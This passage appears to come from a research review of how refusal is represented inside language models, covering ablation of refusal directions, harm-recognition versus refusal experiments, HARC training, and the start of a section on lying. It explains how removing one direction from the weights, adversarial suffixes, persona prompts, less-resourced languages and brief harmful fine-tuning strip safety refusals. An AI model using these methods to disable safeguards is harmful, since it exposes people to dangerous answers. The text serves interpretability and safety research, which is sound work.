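Large joint ablations can also break the model. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* ablated at most 3% of its chosen heads when generating full replies, because removing many could make the output collapse. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) therefore included random controls when it ablated 3,000 connections between components. Ablating the selected connections reduced refusals from 93.8% to 20.3% on 64 prompts. Three matched random sets were tested on a related measure, the odds that a reply would begin with a refusal, and left it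 close to normal. The remaining refusals suggest that the selected connections were not the only route to refusal.

A second remedy is to hold later components at the outputs they had in the intact model, so they can't respond to the ablation. Freezing only the normalization step takes little compute and leaves the rest of the computation unfrozen. It also raised the accuracy of Gong and colleagues' ranking from 94% to 98%. Freezing everything after the ablated component isolates its direct effect, but this would make a head that carries the topic of a request to later layers look irrelevant to refusal, since those layers could no longer react to its absence. Freezing everything also combines activations that might never occur together in normal use.

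Freezing is harder to apply to whole replies, because once an ablated model writes a different first word, its later activations no longer have exact counterparts in the intact run. The method therefore works best for studying the model's choice of next token, which is an imperfect measure of refusal.

The experimenter can also look for conditions in which the backup does not work. If B responds only to explicit words such as "bomb", harmful requests that avoid those words will not activate it, so removing A alone should end refusal. This test does not require a large lesion, but the experimenter must check that A still responds normally to the new wording, and the result may hold only for requests of that kind. Wei and colleagues' pruning experiments may contain an example, since smaller lesions stopped refusals when the prompts were adversarial. Those prompts may have disabled a backup,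 or they may have weakened the same mechanism that the pruning damaged.

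## Testing whether refusal depends on one direction

Backup components are hard to find one at a time, but every attention head and MLP writes to the same residual stream. If the main components and their backups all signal refusal with the same pattern of numbers, an experimenter can disable them together by erasing that pattern from the stream, without knowing which components they are. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, and much of the later work on where refusal sits responds to their result.

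### Finding the direction and removing it

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. For each layer and token position, they averaged the activations over each set and took the difference:

r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

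Anything equally common in both sets cancels out, and their average difference remains. Each layer and position gives a different candidate for r. The researchers tested the candidates on 32 further prompts of each kind and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little other change to the model. This selects for the desired result, so the main tests used different prompts.

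If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, the formula for removing the direction from an activation x is:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

The number r̂ᵀx measures how far x extends along the direction r̂. For example, in two dimensions, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), then r̂ᵀx is 2. The formula subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from x and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no extent along r̂. A real activation has thousands of dimensions, and the formula removes only its component along r̂.

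Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and every token position, so no later component could restore it. When they added it, they did so only at the layer it came from.

A direction is therefore an unusual kind of location, more like a channel that runs the whole depth of the network and that any component can write to or read from. Removing it everywhere tests whether refusal depends on it, but doesn't show which components write the signal, which read it, or at what depth it matters.

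### The tests of necessity and sufficiency

The study covered 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. To test whether refusal requires the direction, the researchers gave the models 100 harmful instructions, both with the direction intact and with it removed. The intact models refused nearly all of the instructions, but the models without the direction refused far less often and gave answers that a separate safety classifier labeled unsafe.

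To test whether the direction is enough to cause refusal, the researchers added it while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse these too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The effect on utility was small. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family.

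| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

This is a much cleaner single dissociation than pruning weights produced in Llama 2. Only truthfulness fell consistently. Some of that drop may be unavoidable, because the truthfulness test includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse to discuss. But part of it comes from the way Arditi and colleagues computed the direction, as a difference of means. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for a direction by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing answers to harmless prompts, and reduced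 the drop by 40% on average. In Gemma 2 9B, truthfulness fell from 61.1 to 52.8 with the difference of means and to 56.7 with the optimized direction.

Llama 2 was an exception in the test of necessity. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction permanently by editing every matrix that writes to the residual stream, then tested the models on a second set of 159 harmful requests. Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of the requests, but to only 4.4% when its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, was included. The smaller Llama-2 models showed the same pattern, while the system prompt made little difference to the Qwen models. Further analysis suggested that the wording of the guidelines didn't fully explain the result. Llama 2 can apparently withhold harmful answers without this direction.

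All these interventions put the model in an artificial state, so it also matters whether the direction varies with refusal when nobody edits the activations. Arditi and colleagues checked this only in one small model, Qwen 1.8B, with a single adversarial suffix, a string of odd text that makes the model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. The suffix reduced the activations' alignment with the direction almost to the level for harmless requests, whereas random suffixes of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that wrote most strongly to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

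*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) describes a comparable failure in translated requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with about 8% of harmful requests in widely used languages such as English and Spanish, but with over 70% in languages with less training data. In some of these languages, including Turkish and Hindi, a probe could still detect harm in the model's activations, but the activations did not extend far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal.

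### Several directions that pass the same tests

Removing one direction does not always end refusal. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), doing so cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. The remaining refusals might depend on other directions, which Wollschläger and colleagues looked for directly.

The researchers searched for cones of refusal directions. A cone here is the set of all mixtures of a few perpendicular directions in which no direction has a negative weight. They trained these directions so that removing any one of them, or a random mixture of them, would stop refusals, and adding it would cause refusals. They then tested 256 mixtures from each cone. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. More of the mixtures worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew, though this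 effect was weaker in larger Qwen models.

Perpendicular directions may still depend on each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, a second one perpendicular to it became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between had combined them. They therefore defined a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this standard. Each was less effective on its own than the one before, but in Gemma 2 2B, removing them together stopped more refusals with each direction added, and removing four or more stopped more than removing the original difference-of-means direction.

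One mechanism can depend on several directions, so the researchers' conclusion that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal doesn't follow. Suppose a model has a single mechanism for refusing, which adds two numbers in its activations and triggers a refusal when the sum exceeds 4. Each number lies along its own direction, and removing one leaves the other unchanged. If a harmful request sets both to 3, removing either leaves a sum of 3, so the model complies. Adding 5 to either number on a harmless request makes the model refuse. Removing both numbers would also stop refusals of more strongly harmful requests.

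This also differs from redundancy, because refusal needs the combined signal and each direction matters. Coalson and Hong showed that training can produce redundant directions too, so the number of refusal directions is not fixed across language models.

The search may also have favored similar directions. Wollschläger and colleagues removed the original difference-of-means direction from the models and used the resulting answers as the search's target examples of compliance. They acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have limited how distinct the mechanisms they found could be.

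### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, for example because a question is incomplete or assumes they have a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs in Gemma-2-9B scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Directions computed from different samples of the same kind of refusal scored about 0.95 or more, so sampling noise alone does not explain the differences between kinds.

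Adding these directions still had very similar effects. At the main strength tested in Gemma, each of the 11 made the model refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of benign ones. Rates this high could hide differences between the directions, but their effects were also similar in Llama-3-8B at a strength where the model refused only 46–60% of the prompts it should refuse and 30–34% of benign ones.

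The directions differed more in how they made the model refuse. In Gemma, the direction from questions that treat the model as human made it say it lacked the ability, while the main safety direction made it cite safety or ethics. This contrast was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where many of the non-safety directions also produced refusals that cited safety.

Removal exposed larger differences. The table gives the share of refusals that became non-refusals, on prompts the intact model had correctly refused.

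| Direction removed | Qwen-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From general safety refusals | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| From all 11 kinds mixed together | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The mixed direction is still a single direction, so its success suggests that the 11 kinds share a large component. Even so, between 13% and 31% of refusals remained. The paper also reports that removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30–50% on the other kinds, which is hard to reconcile with the very low figures in the first row.

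*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* comes closest to a double dissociation. It used a sparse autoencoder to remove 250 features at a time from Gemma-2-9B, either those most active on harmful requests or those most active on questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt says.

| Features removed | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses questions about itself |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
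| Those for harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Those for questions about itself | 95% | 35% |

This pattern is DD2, the stricter form of double dissociation. But each figure rests on only 10 to 20 prompts, and the 35% depends on the scoring method. The table's figures come from a phrase-based classifier. When a model judged the replies instead, it found that the second lesion mostly turned outright refusals into evasions. By its scores, only 10% of the replies neither refused nor evaded the question, and the rise in compliance was too small to distinguish from zero. The second lesion may therefore have mostly changed how the model refused.

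A model may also refuse because its prompt tells it to. Wang and colleagues instructed Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B to refuse every request, and removing the directions behind safety refusals did little to stop the models from refusing. They then computed new directions from refusals and helpful answers to the same harmless questions. Removing up to five of these at once still left Llama refusing, and it made Qwen's replies less coherent. Without the instruction, removing one direction was enough to stop safety refusals, and removing more added little. Instructed refusal may have no simple direction, or the three standard methods they tried may have failed to find it. Either way, the result may help explain why Llama 2's system prompt protected it so well.

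### From the internal margin to the written reply

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, studied models that combine a speech front end with a text model that already has safety training. They wanted to know which part produced the refusal signal for spoken requests, and they measured refusal by both the first token of the reply and the full text.

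They defined the refusal margin as the log ratio of the probability that the reply opens with a refusal word such as "Sorry" to the probability that it opens with a compliant word such as "Sure". Unlike Arditi and colleagues, they removed the direction at one layer at a time, using its value at that layer, to see at which layers the margin depended on it.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction at layer 16 lowered the margin by 7.10 on kinds of harm not used to compute the direction. Removing the corresponding direction where the speech front end meets the text model lowered it by 0.013. Removing the direction at layer 8 changed the margin by only 0.10, even though the activations there separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. Removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01, which could mean that later layers normally repair the loss at an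 earlier one, or that removing the direction at layer 15 alone has a large effect.

Part of the effect at layer 16 may come from phrasing, because only the harmless requests followed templates. The drop was 1.79 with naturally written harmless requests.

Foo and Lee then checked whether removing the direction changed the full replies. The table shows the four models in which they tested the direction on unfamiliar kinds of harm. The third column is the sum of the first two.

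| Model | Margin before | Change on removal | Implied margin after | Refusals turned into harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | −1.48 | 0.49 |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 5.43 | 0.10 |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 2.15 | 0.00 |

Similar changes in the margin had very different effects on behavior, probably in large part because the starting margins differed. At a margin of 5.43, Ultravox would still be over 200 times as likely to open with a refusal word as with a compliant one, while DeSTA would be about nine times as likely. The third column is only a rough guide, because most of the starting margins and changes come from separate runs.

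Voxtral doesn't fit this explanation. Its implied margin after removal favors compliance more than Qwen's does, yet fewer of its refusals became harmful answers. It also refused only 60% of harmful requests before removal, so its safety training may have been too weak for a fair comparison. DeSTA's score of zero doesn't show that its refusals are independent of the direction, since removing the direction at every layer might have had a larger effect.

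*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) demonstrates the gap more directly. Pushing activations along a direction just before the reply began made every reply to one group of questions open with a typical refusal word, but a judge classed only 30% of those replies as refusals. A reply can begin "As of 2024" and go on to state a fact. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its activations, gave the same result on the judge's measure. In this experiment, the direction determined the first word, and the model generated the rest of the reply as usual.

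The gap is likely to be wider in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that this written reasoning affected whether four such models refused. They made one model begin its reasoning about an identity theft request in different ways. The model nearly always complied when its reasoning began by trying to figure out how someone might commit the crime, and always refused when it began by noting that someone was asking how to commit it.

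Removing the refusal direction increased harmful answers in all four models, but less reliably than in models that answer without reasoning first. It also typically lowered their performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30%. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), steering at the end of the instruction reversed at most 39% of refusals when the model kept its original reasoning and 70% when the researchers suppressed it. Removing a direction from a model's activations does not erase reasons to refuse that the model has already written down, so it can still use them.

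### What necessity and sufficiency establish

In the models that Arditi and colleagues tested, the two results together show that the direction controls whether a model refuses an ordinary harmful request. But an added vector could produce refusals by a route the model never normally uses. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* tested this in Qwen2.5-7B by damaging the connections that write to the direction, then restoring the direction's natural value.

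Removing 3,000 of these connections lowered the log-odds of a refusal from 4.9 to −9.7. Restoring only the activations' component along the direction, at one layer, raised the log-odds to 4.1, recovering 94% of the drop. Nearly everything those connections contributed to the start of a refusal therefore passed through this one direction.

A direction that controls a behavior well may not produce such a result. The same study found a direction that strongly reduced sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. But replacing only the activations' component along that direction accounted for less than a third of the difference between the model's sycophantic and ordinary behavior.

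Removing the refusal direction can also affect behaviors other than refusal. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) studied attacks in which someone else writes the opening of a model's reply. It asked models whether they had intended their replies, and measured how much more often they said yes for ordinary replies than for ones an attacker had started. In Gemma-3-27B, removing the refusal direction shrank this gap to 2.4 percentage points, while removing random directions left an average gap of 17.6 points. General knowledge scores hardly changed, so a standard utility test would have missed the effect. In Qwen3-14B, however, removing a random direction narrowed the gap about as much as removing the refusal direction did.

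Arditi and colleagues also leave open what the direction represents. They call their study an existence proof and note that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that it may represent something else, such as danger. The difference of means can't separate these possibilities, because the harmful prompts differ from the harmless ones both in being harmful and in leading the model to refuse.

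## Separating harm recognition from refusal

To tell whether a signal inside a model represents harm or refusal, a researcher needs harmful prompts that the model answers or harmless prompts that it refuses. Some of these prompts are available because models occasionally make both mistakes.

### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used such mistakes to compare activations at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. These positions differ because a chat model's prompt includes a few formatting tokens after the instruction, which mark the end of the user's turn before the reply begins. At both positions, the model has read the full request.

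They chose these positions because removing the formatting tokens made models refuse far fewer harmful instructions. Refusal therefore seems to form, at least sometimes, while the model processes those tokens.

The researchers located two clusters of activations, one for harmful instructions that the model refused and one for harmless instructions that it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to the activations for the model's mistakes, meaning harmful instructions that it answered and harmless instructions that it refused.

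| Mistake | At the last instruction token | At the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to answered harmless |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Closer to answered harmless | Closer to refused harmful |

Activations at the end of the instruction group by whether the instruction is harmful, while those at the end of the prompt group by whether the model refuses. Among the neighboring tokens the researchers checked, the last instruction token was the only one where, in every model, activations grouped by harmfulness both when the model refused harmless instructions and when it complied with harmful ones.

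This evidence is only a correlation, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the last prompt token may also encode harmfulness, but incorrectly. If a model came to represent a harmless question as harmful while processing the formatting tokens, its activations would move to the harmful cluster and it would refuse, even without a separate refusal signal.

### The reply inversion task

To get causal evidence, the researchers computed a harmfulness direction, the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions at the last instruction token. In Llama 2, this direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction (cosine similarity of about 0.1). But adding either direction to the activations for harmless requests made models refuse them, so counting refusals can't distinguish the two.

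The reply inversion task is designed to make them push the reply in opposite directions. In the examples that Zhao and colleagues give, it works like this:

1. The prompt states that a user wants to make a cake and asks whether this could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
2. Without any intervention, the model answers "No". If the user wants to make a bomb, it answers "Certainly".
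3. Adding the harmfulness direction to the cake prompt changes the answer to "Certainly".
4. Adding the refusal direction to the cake prompt leaves the answer at "No".
5. On the bomb prompt, subtracting the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "No". So does adding the refusal direction.

A model normally responds to harmful requests with negative words such as "Sorry" or "I cannot", but here the correct response to harm is an affirmative word. A direction that makes a request seem harmful should therefore produce "Certainly", while one that only promotes refusal language should produce "No".

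The results fit this prediction, but a commenter on the online version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that answering "No" is not a refusal, since a model that refused would decline to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting words that convey refusal. They said that without the instruction to choose between the two words, a steered model might decline to answer or still say something like "No".

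This also makes it hard to tell whether the refusal direction affects the judgment of harm. The answer to the cake prompt is already "No", so if the direction made the cake seem somewhat harmful, its pull towards "No" could hide the change. For the bomb prompt, a simple preference for the word "No" is a much more plausible explanation than the direction making a bomb seem harmless. Neutral labels would avoid the problem. The model could answer A for harmful and B for harmless on half the prompts, with the labels swapped on the rest.

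### A chain or two independent systems

If we accept the results of the inversion task, the effects on a harmless request look like this.

| Direction added | Judges the request harmful | Refuses the request |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Harmfulness | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal | No | Yes |

This is a single dissociation, because the harmfulness direction changes both results. We would expect this if recognizing harm triggers refusal, since interfering with recognition would then also affect refusal, but not the reverse. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) found evidence of this causal link in two chat models. Harm and refusal had separate sets of features, but the harm features had a clear causal effect on the refusal features.

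A double dissociation also requires an intervention that removes recognition and spares refusal, which is missing. If refusal depends on recognition, ordinary harmful requests can't produce this result, because nothing triggers refusal once recognition is removed. An experimenter could instead use requests that models decline for other reasons, such as incomplete questions. The double dissociation would be complete if removing the harmfulness direction impaired judgments of harm but left these refusals intact, and removing a refusal direction stopped these refusals but left judgments of harm intact.

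The mistakes and the steering results together count against a single shared signal. Suppose one number in the model measures harm, and the model judges a request harmful when the number exceeds *a* and refuses when it exceeds *b*. If the model answers a request it judges harmful, the number must be above *a* and below *b*, so *a* is the lower threshold. If it refuses a request it judges harmless, *b* must be the lower threshold. A model that used one number this way therefore couldn't make both kinds of mistake.

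Zhao and colleagues report both kinds of case, which is their best evidence that the signals are separate. But they infer the model's judgment of harm from the cluster an activation falls into for ordinary prompts, and from the inversion task for steered prompts.

### What remains when refusal is gone

Zhao and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions. The fine-tuning reversed the models' refusals but left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. The researchers therefore built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by its position between the two clusters. Latent Guard was 75% accurate on harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. A detector based on the refusal signal would probably have missed many of these prompts, since some successful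 attacks suppress refusal while leaving the harmfulness signal strong.

The fine-tuning result tests the dissociation between harm recognition and refusal in only one direction. Training rewarded the model for answering harmful requests, but not for misjudging harm. A matched comparison would also require training a copy of the model to call harmful requests harmless, then checking whether it still refused them.

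We also can't infer much about how a model uses a signal from the fact that the signal remains readable. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, separated harmful from harmless instructions with a linear direction in 12 models, including base models and models with refusal removed. If a signal is present without safety training, it is not very surprising that it survives when further training undoes the refusals.

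A stronger test measures judgment through the model's behavior. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3-7B. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the moral judgment score barely changed (0.73 and 0.75 in the two conditions). This is another single dissociation, but the baselines are poorly matched because refusals started at only 25%. Judging whether an act is wrong is also not quite the same as recognizing a harmful request.

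OLMo's developers have released versions of the model from different stages of training, so Reblitz-Richardson could also check when each signal appeared. The directions for moral content had nearly settled by the end of pretraining, with a cosine similarity of 0.999 to their final pretraining form. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later training left them there. The refusal direction seems to have formed mostly after pretraining, since its similarity to its closest counterpart in the base model was only 0.155, against about 0.07 for a matched chance comparison.

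The study also swapped parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests to find which information refusal depended on. Swapping a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as swapping a larger set of moral directions, whereas moral judgment depended on more of the set. This again suggests that refusal comes after recognition of harm and depends on it. But about three-quarters of the causal input to refusal lay outside the moral directions, and the finding about the single harm direction may be specific to OLMo, since refusal in Llama appeared to draw on a broader range of moral content.

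### Adding recognition with the safety heads disabled

In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) claim a full double dissociation between recognizing harm and refusing. They used a search algorithm to find attention heads that refusal depended on in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, then recorded each model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts with these heads on and off.

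They trained simple classifiers to extract two vectors from these recordings. The recognition vector separates harmful from harmless prompts when the heads are off. The refusal vector is roughly a difference of differences:

(harmful, heads on − harmful, heads off) − (harmless, heads on − harmless, heads off)

The first bracket contains everything the heads contribute on harmful prompts. Subtracting the second bracket removes what they contribute on every prompt, which should leave the part specific to refusal.

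In the central experiment, the researchers disabled the heads and added the recognition vector at strengths from 1 to 20 on harmful prompts. The output became more explicit and toxic, but the refusal rate stayed at 0%. They conclude that without these heads, even strong recognition of harm does not produce a refusal.

That conclusion is plausible, but the result would be the same if the heads carry the harm signal to the stage that produces refusals. Disabling them would then block the signal, however strong it was before reaching them. The experiment also lacks a positive control, because Wu and colleagues added the refusal vector only to models whose heads were on. If adding it with the heads off had restored refusals, we would know that the damaged model could still refuse. Without that check, the 0% refusal rate may be a floor effect. Wu and colleagues also counted refusals by phrase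 matching, which is unreliable for damaged models.

In a second experiment, the researchers left the heads active and used 100 ambiguous prompts, half story openings and half requests for instructions. They added the recognition vector and counted how many replies showed a harmful interpretation of the prompt. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Harmful interpretations | Share of these that were refusals | Refusals per 100 prompts |
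|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 9.5% | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 93.2% | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 93.8% | 90 |

In Mistral and Qwen, inducing a harmful interpretation nearly always induced a refusal too, so harm recognition and refusal were not separated. Llama usually wrote something dark and added a warning instead of refusing, which shows that it could recognize harm without refusing.

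The vector may have had a weaker effect on Llama, which gave fewer than half as many harmful interpretations as Qwen. If refusal needs a stronger harm signal than a harmful interpretation does, adding the vector at greater strength might have made Llama refuse as well. The kind of prompt may also matter. Continuing a story in a sinister way breaks few rules, and Wu and colleagues suggest that because the prompts violated no instructions, Llama did not refuse them. In their examples, the steered model wrote grim stories but became defensive when asked for instructions. Separate refusal rates for the two halves of the prompt set would show how much of the difference comes from the kind of prompt.

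To test the other half of the double dissociation, the researchers added the refusal vector to harmless prompts from two datasets. Llama's refusals rose from zero to 96% on one and 64% on the other. The increases were smaller in Mistral (42% and 6%) and Qwen (18% and 28%). But this experiment measured only refusals. To complete the double dissociation, they would also have needed to show that the models still treated the prompts as harmless, as Zhao and colleagues tried to do with the inversion task.

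### Two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B

The feature-removal experiments in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* show the crossover that the other studies lack, at least when a phrase matcher counts the refusals. However, they separate refusals of harmful requests from refusals of questions about the model itself, and do not test whether harm recognition is separate from refusal.

A second model also rated each reply's compliance from 0 to 5. The table shows how much the average rating rose after each removal, with 95% confidence intervals.

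| Layer | Features removed | Prompts | Rise in compliance | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Harmful requests | Harmful requests | 0.85 | 0.30 to 1.50 |
| 20 | Harmful requests | Questions about itself | 0.05 | −0.25 to 0.35 |
| 20 | Questions about itself | Questions about itself | 0.20 | −0.15 to 0.55 |
| 20 | Questions about itself | Harmful requests | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.15 |
| 31 | Harmful requests | Harmful requests | 0.75 | 0.15 to 1.50 |
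| 31 | Harmful requests | Questions about itself | 0.65 | 0.05 to 1.35 |

The effects separate best at layer 20, but on this measure only half of the crossover is convincing. Removing the harmful-request features clearly affected harmful requests more than removing the other set did. For questions about the model itself, the effects of the two lesions differ by only 0.15, which is small compared with the width of the intervals.

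Before any features are removed, the refusal rates for harmful requests and for questions about the tested model are the same when measured by phrase matching, but differ when a judge model classifies the replies. The judge classed every reply to a harmful request as an outright refusal, but only 65% of replies to questions about the tested model, with the other 35% classed as evasions. Refusals of these questions were therefore softer to begin with. Removing random features changed neither rate, so general damage is an unlikely explanation.

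At layer 31, removing the harmful-request features had almost the same effect on questions about the model as on harmful requests. The paper still favors two separate refusal circuits over two classifiers that feed one circuit, because the effects first appear at layer 9 for questions about the model and at layer 20 for harmful requests.

This argument is weak, because two classifiers could also form at different depths before feeding the same circuit. A shared stage late in the network would more easily explain the leak at layer 31. The features also support this explanation. At layer 9, those most associated with harmful requests concerned topics such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions, while at layer 31 they concerned apologies and safety warnings. The removal at layer 31 may therefore have damaged the general mechanism for writing refusals, which the search picked up because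 harmful requests lead to refusals.

In a further experiment, Gemma responded to questions about itself with the harmful-request direction added. It still refused more than 80% of the time, but in different words. Terms for danger and illegality, and stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 when random directions were added. Adding the direction for questions about the model to harmful requests had a much smaller effect, raising phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75.

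This change in wording could come from a shared refusal circuit that takes its reasons from whichever classifier is more active, or from a separate circuit for harmful requests that takes over the reply. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could look for a late component whose removal stops both kinds of refusal while leaving both classifiers' signals intact. The study tested only 3 of Gemma's 42 layers, so such a component could be in a layer it didn't test.

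### Training the two signals to occur together

If training produces the gap between recognition and refusal, different training should be able to narrow it. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *HARC*. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in later layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.05 to 0.17 through most of the network.

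They also found that different attacks on Llama disrupted different signals. Prompts that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. Requests reworded by another model suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal strong. This looks like a double dissociation between the two signals, but it comes from changing the prompts, not from damaging the model. The reworded requests also succeeded even though the refusal signal was active, so the strength of that signal evidently doesn't settle what the model will do.

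HARC trains LoRA adapters to make both signals strong on harmful prompts. Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the activation at the last instruction token, and let p_ref be the corresponding value for refusal after the formatting tokens. The training penalty on a harmful prompt is:

max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

If an attack leaves p_harm at 0.6 but lowers p_ref to 0.1, the penalty is 0 + 0.4, and training raises the refusal signal. On harmless prompts, the method penalizes each signal whenever it is positive. It applies similar penalties while the model writes its reply, because Chua and colleagues found that a harmfulness signal often appeared during the reply even when it was absent at the end of the prompt.

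After training, the two directions were more similar in the trained layers and the layers after them. The table compares HARC with ordinary refusal training on the same data. Attack success is an average over four attacks, and over-refusal is the refusal rate on one set of harmless prompts.

| Model | Training | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 43.0% | 10.9% |
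| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary refusal training | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% |

HARC barely changed the model's general ability. But HARC also penalizes changes to the model's answers on harmless prompts, which the ordinary training did not, and that penalty could account for much of the difference in over-refusal.

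The difference in results between attacks is better evidence that the coupling matters. HARC reduced the success rate of reworded requests against Llama from 47% to 6%, but that of requests disguised as code only from 35% to 29%. The disguised requests had activated neither signal at the end of the prompt, so there was little for the training to strengthen.

These results show that training can change how closely the two signals go together, so their separation is not a fixed property of transformers. They don't show that ordinary safety training created the separation. The OLMo checkpoints are more direct evidence that it did, since the refusal direction took shape mostly after pretraining. A higher cosine similarity also doesn't prove that refusal now depends more on recognition, because the penalty encourages each signal to be strong, and a model could achieve that through two unconnected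 routes. Removing the harmfulness direction from a HARC model and measuring the refusal signal would test whether refusal depends on recognition.

The coupling is also easy to undo. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples broke HARC's protection. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the method changing such a small part of the model's activations.

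## Patching activations to locate honesty

Unlike a refusal, a lie usually can't be identified from a model's reply alone, because the same false answer could come from ignorance. To locate honesty, researchers therefore need some evidence of what the model represents internally. Many have used activation patching on models they told to lie.

### Honesty and truthfulness

A truthful model avoids false statements, while an honest model avoids contradicting what it internally represents as true. Suppose a model represents Sydney as the capital of Australia. If it answers "Sydney", it is honest but not truthful. If someone tells it to lie and it answers "Canberra", it is truthful by accident but not honest. A test that only checks answers against the facts would misjudge the model's honesty in both cases.

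Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, reduced this problem by using easy true-or-false statements. They kept only statements that a smaller Llama model classified correctly with a probability above 85%, then told Llama-2-70B to lie about them. With the best lying prompts, it often got fewer than 5% right. Guessing would get about half right, so a model that is nearly always wrong must be telling true from false and then giving the opposite answer.

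A probe that detects whether a statement is true can fail to detect whether the model is being honest. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements in Llama-3.3-70B. The probes transferred well from one kind to another. But they scored about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, on statements made under the instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person, where a true statement counts as the lie. They did no better at detecting when the model abandoned its original answer, right or wrong, to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so the model contains a more general signal that probes trained on ordinary facts don't detect.

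### Patching in both directions

In a typical patching experiment on lying, the researcher:

1. runs the model on a statement with an honest prompt and records its activations (the clean run);
2. runs it on the same statement with an instruction to lie (the corrupted run);
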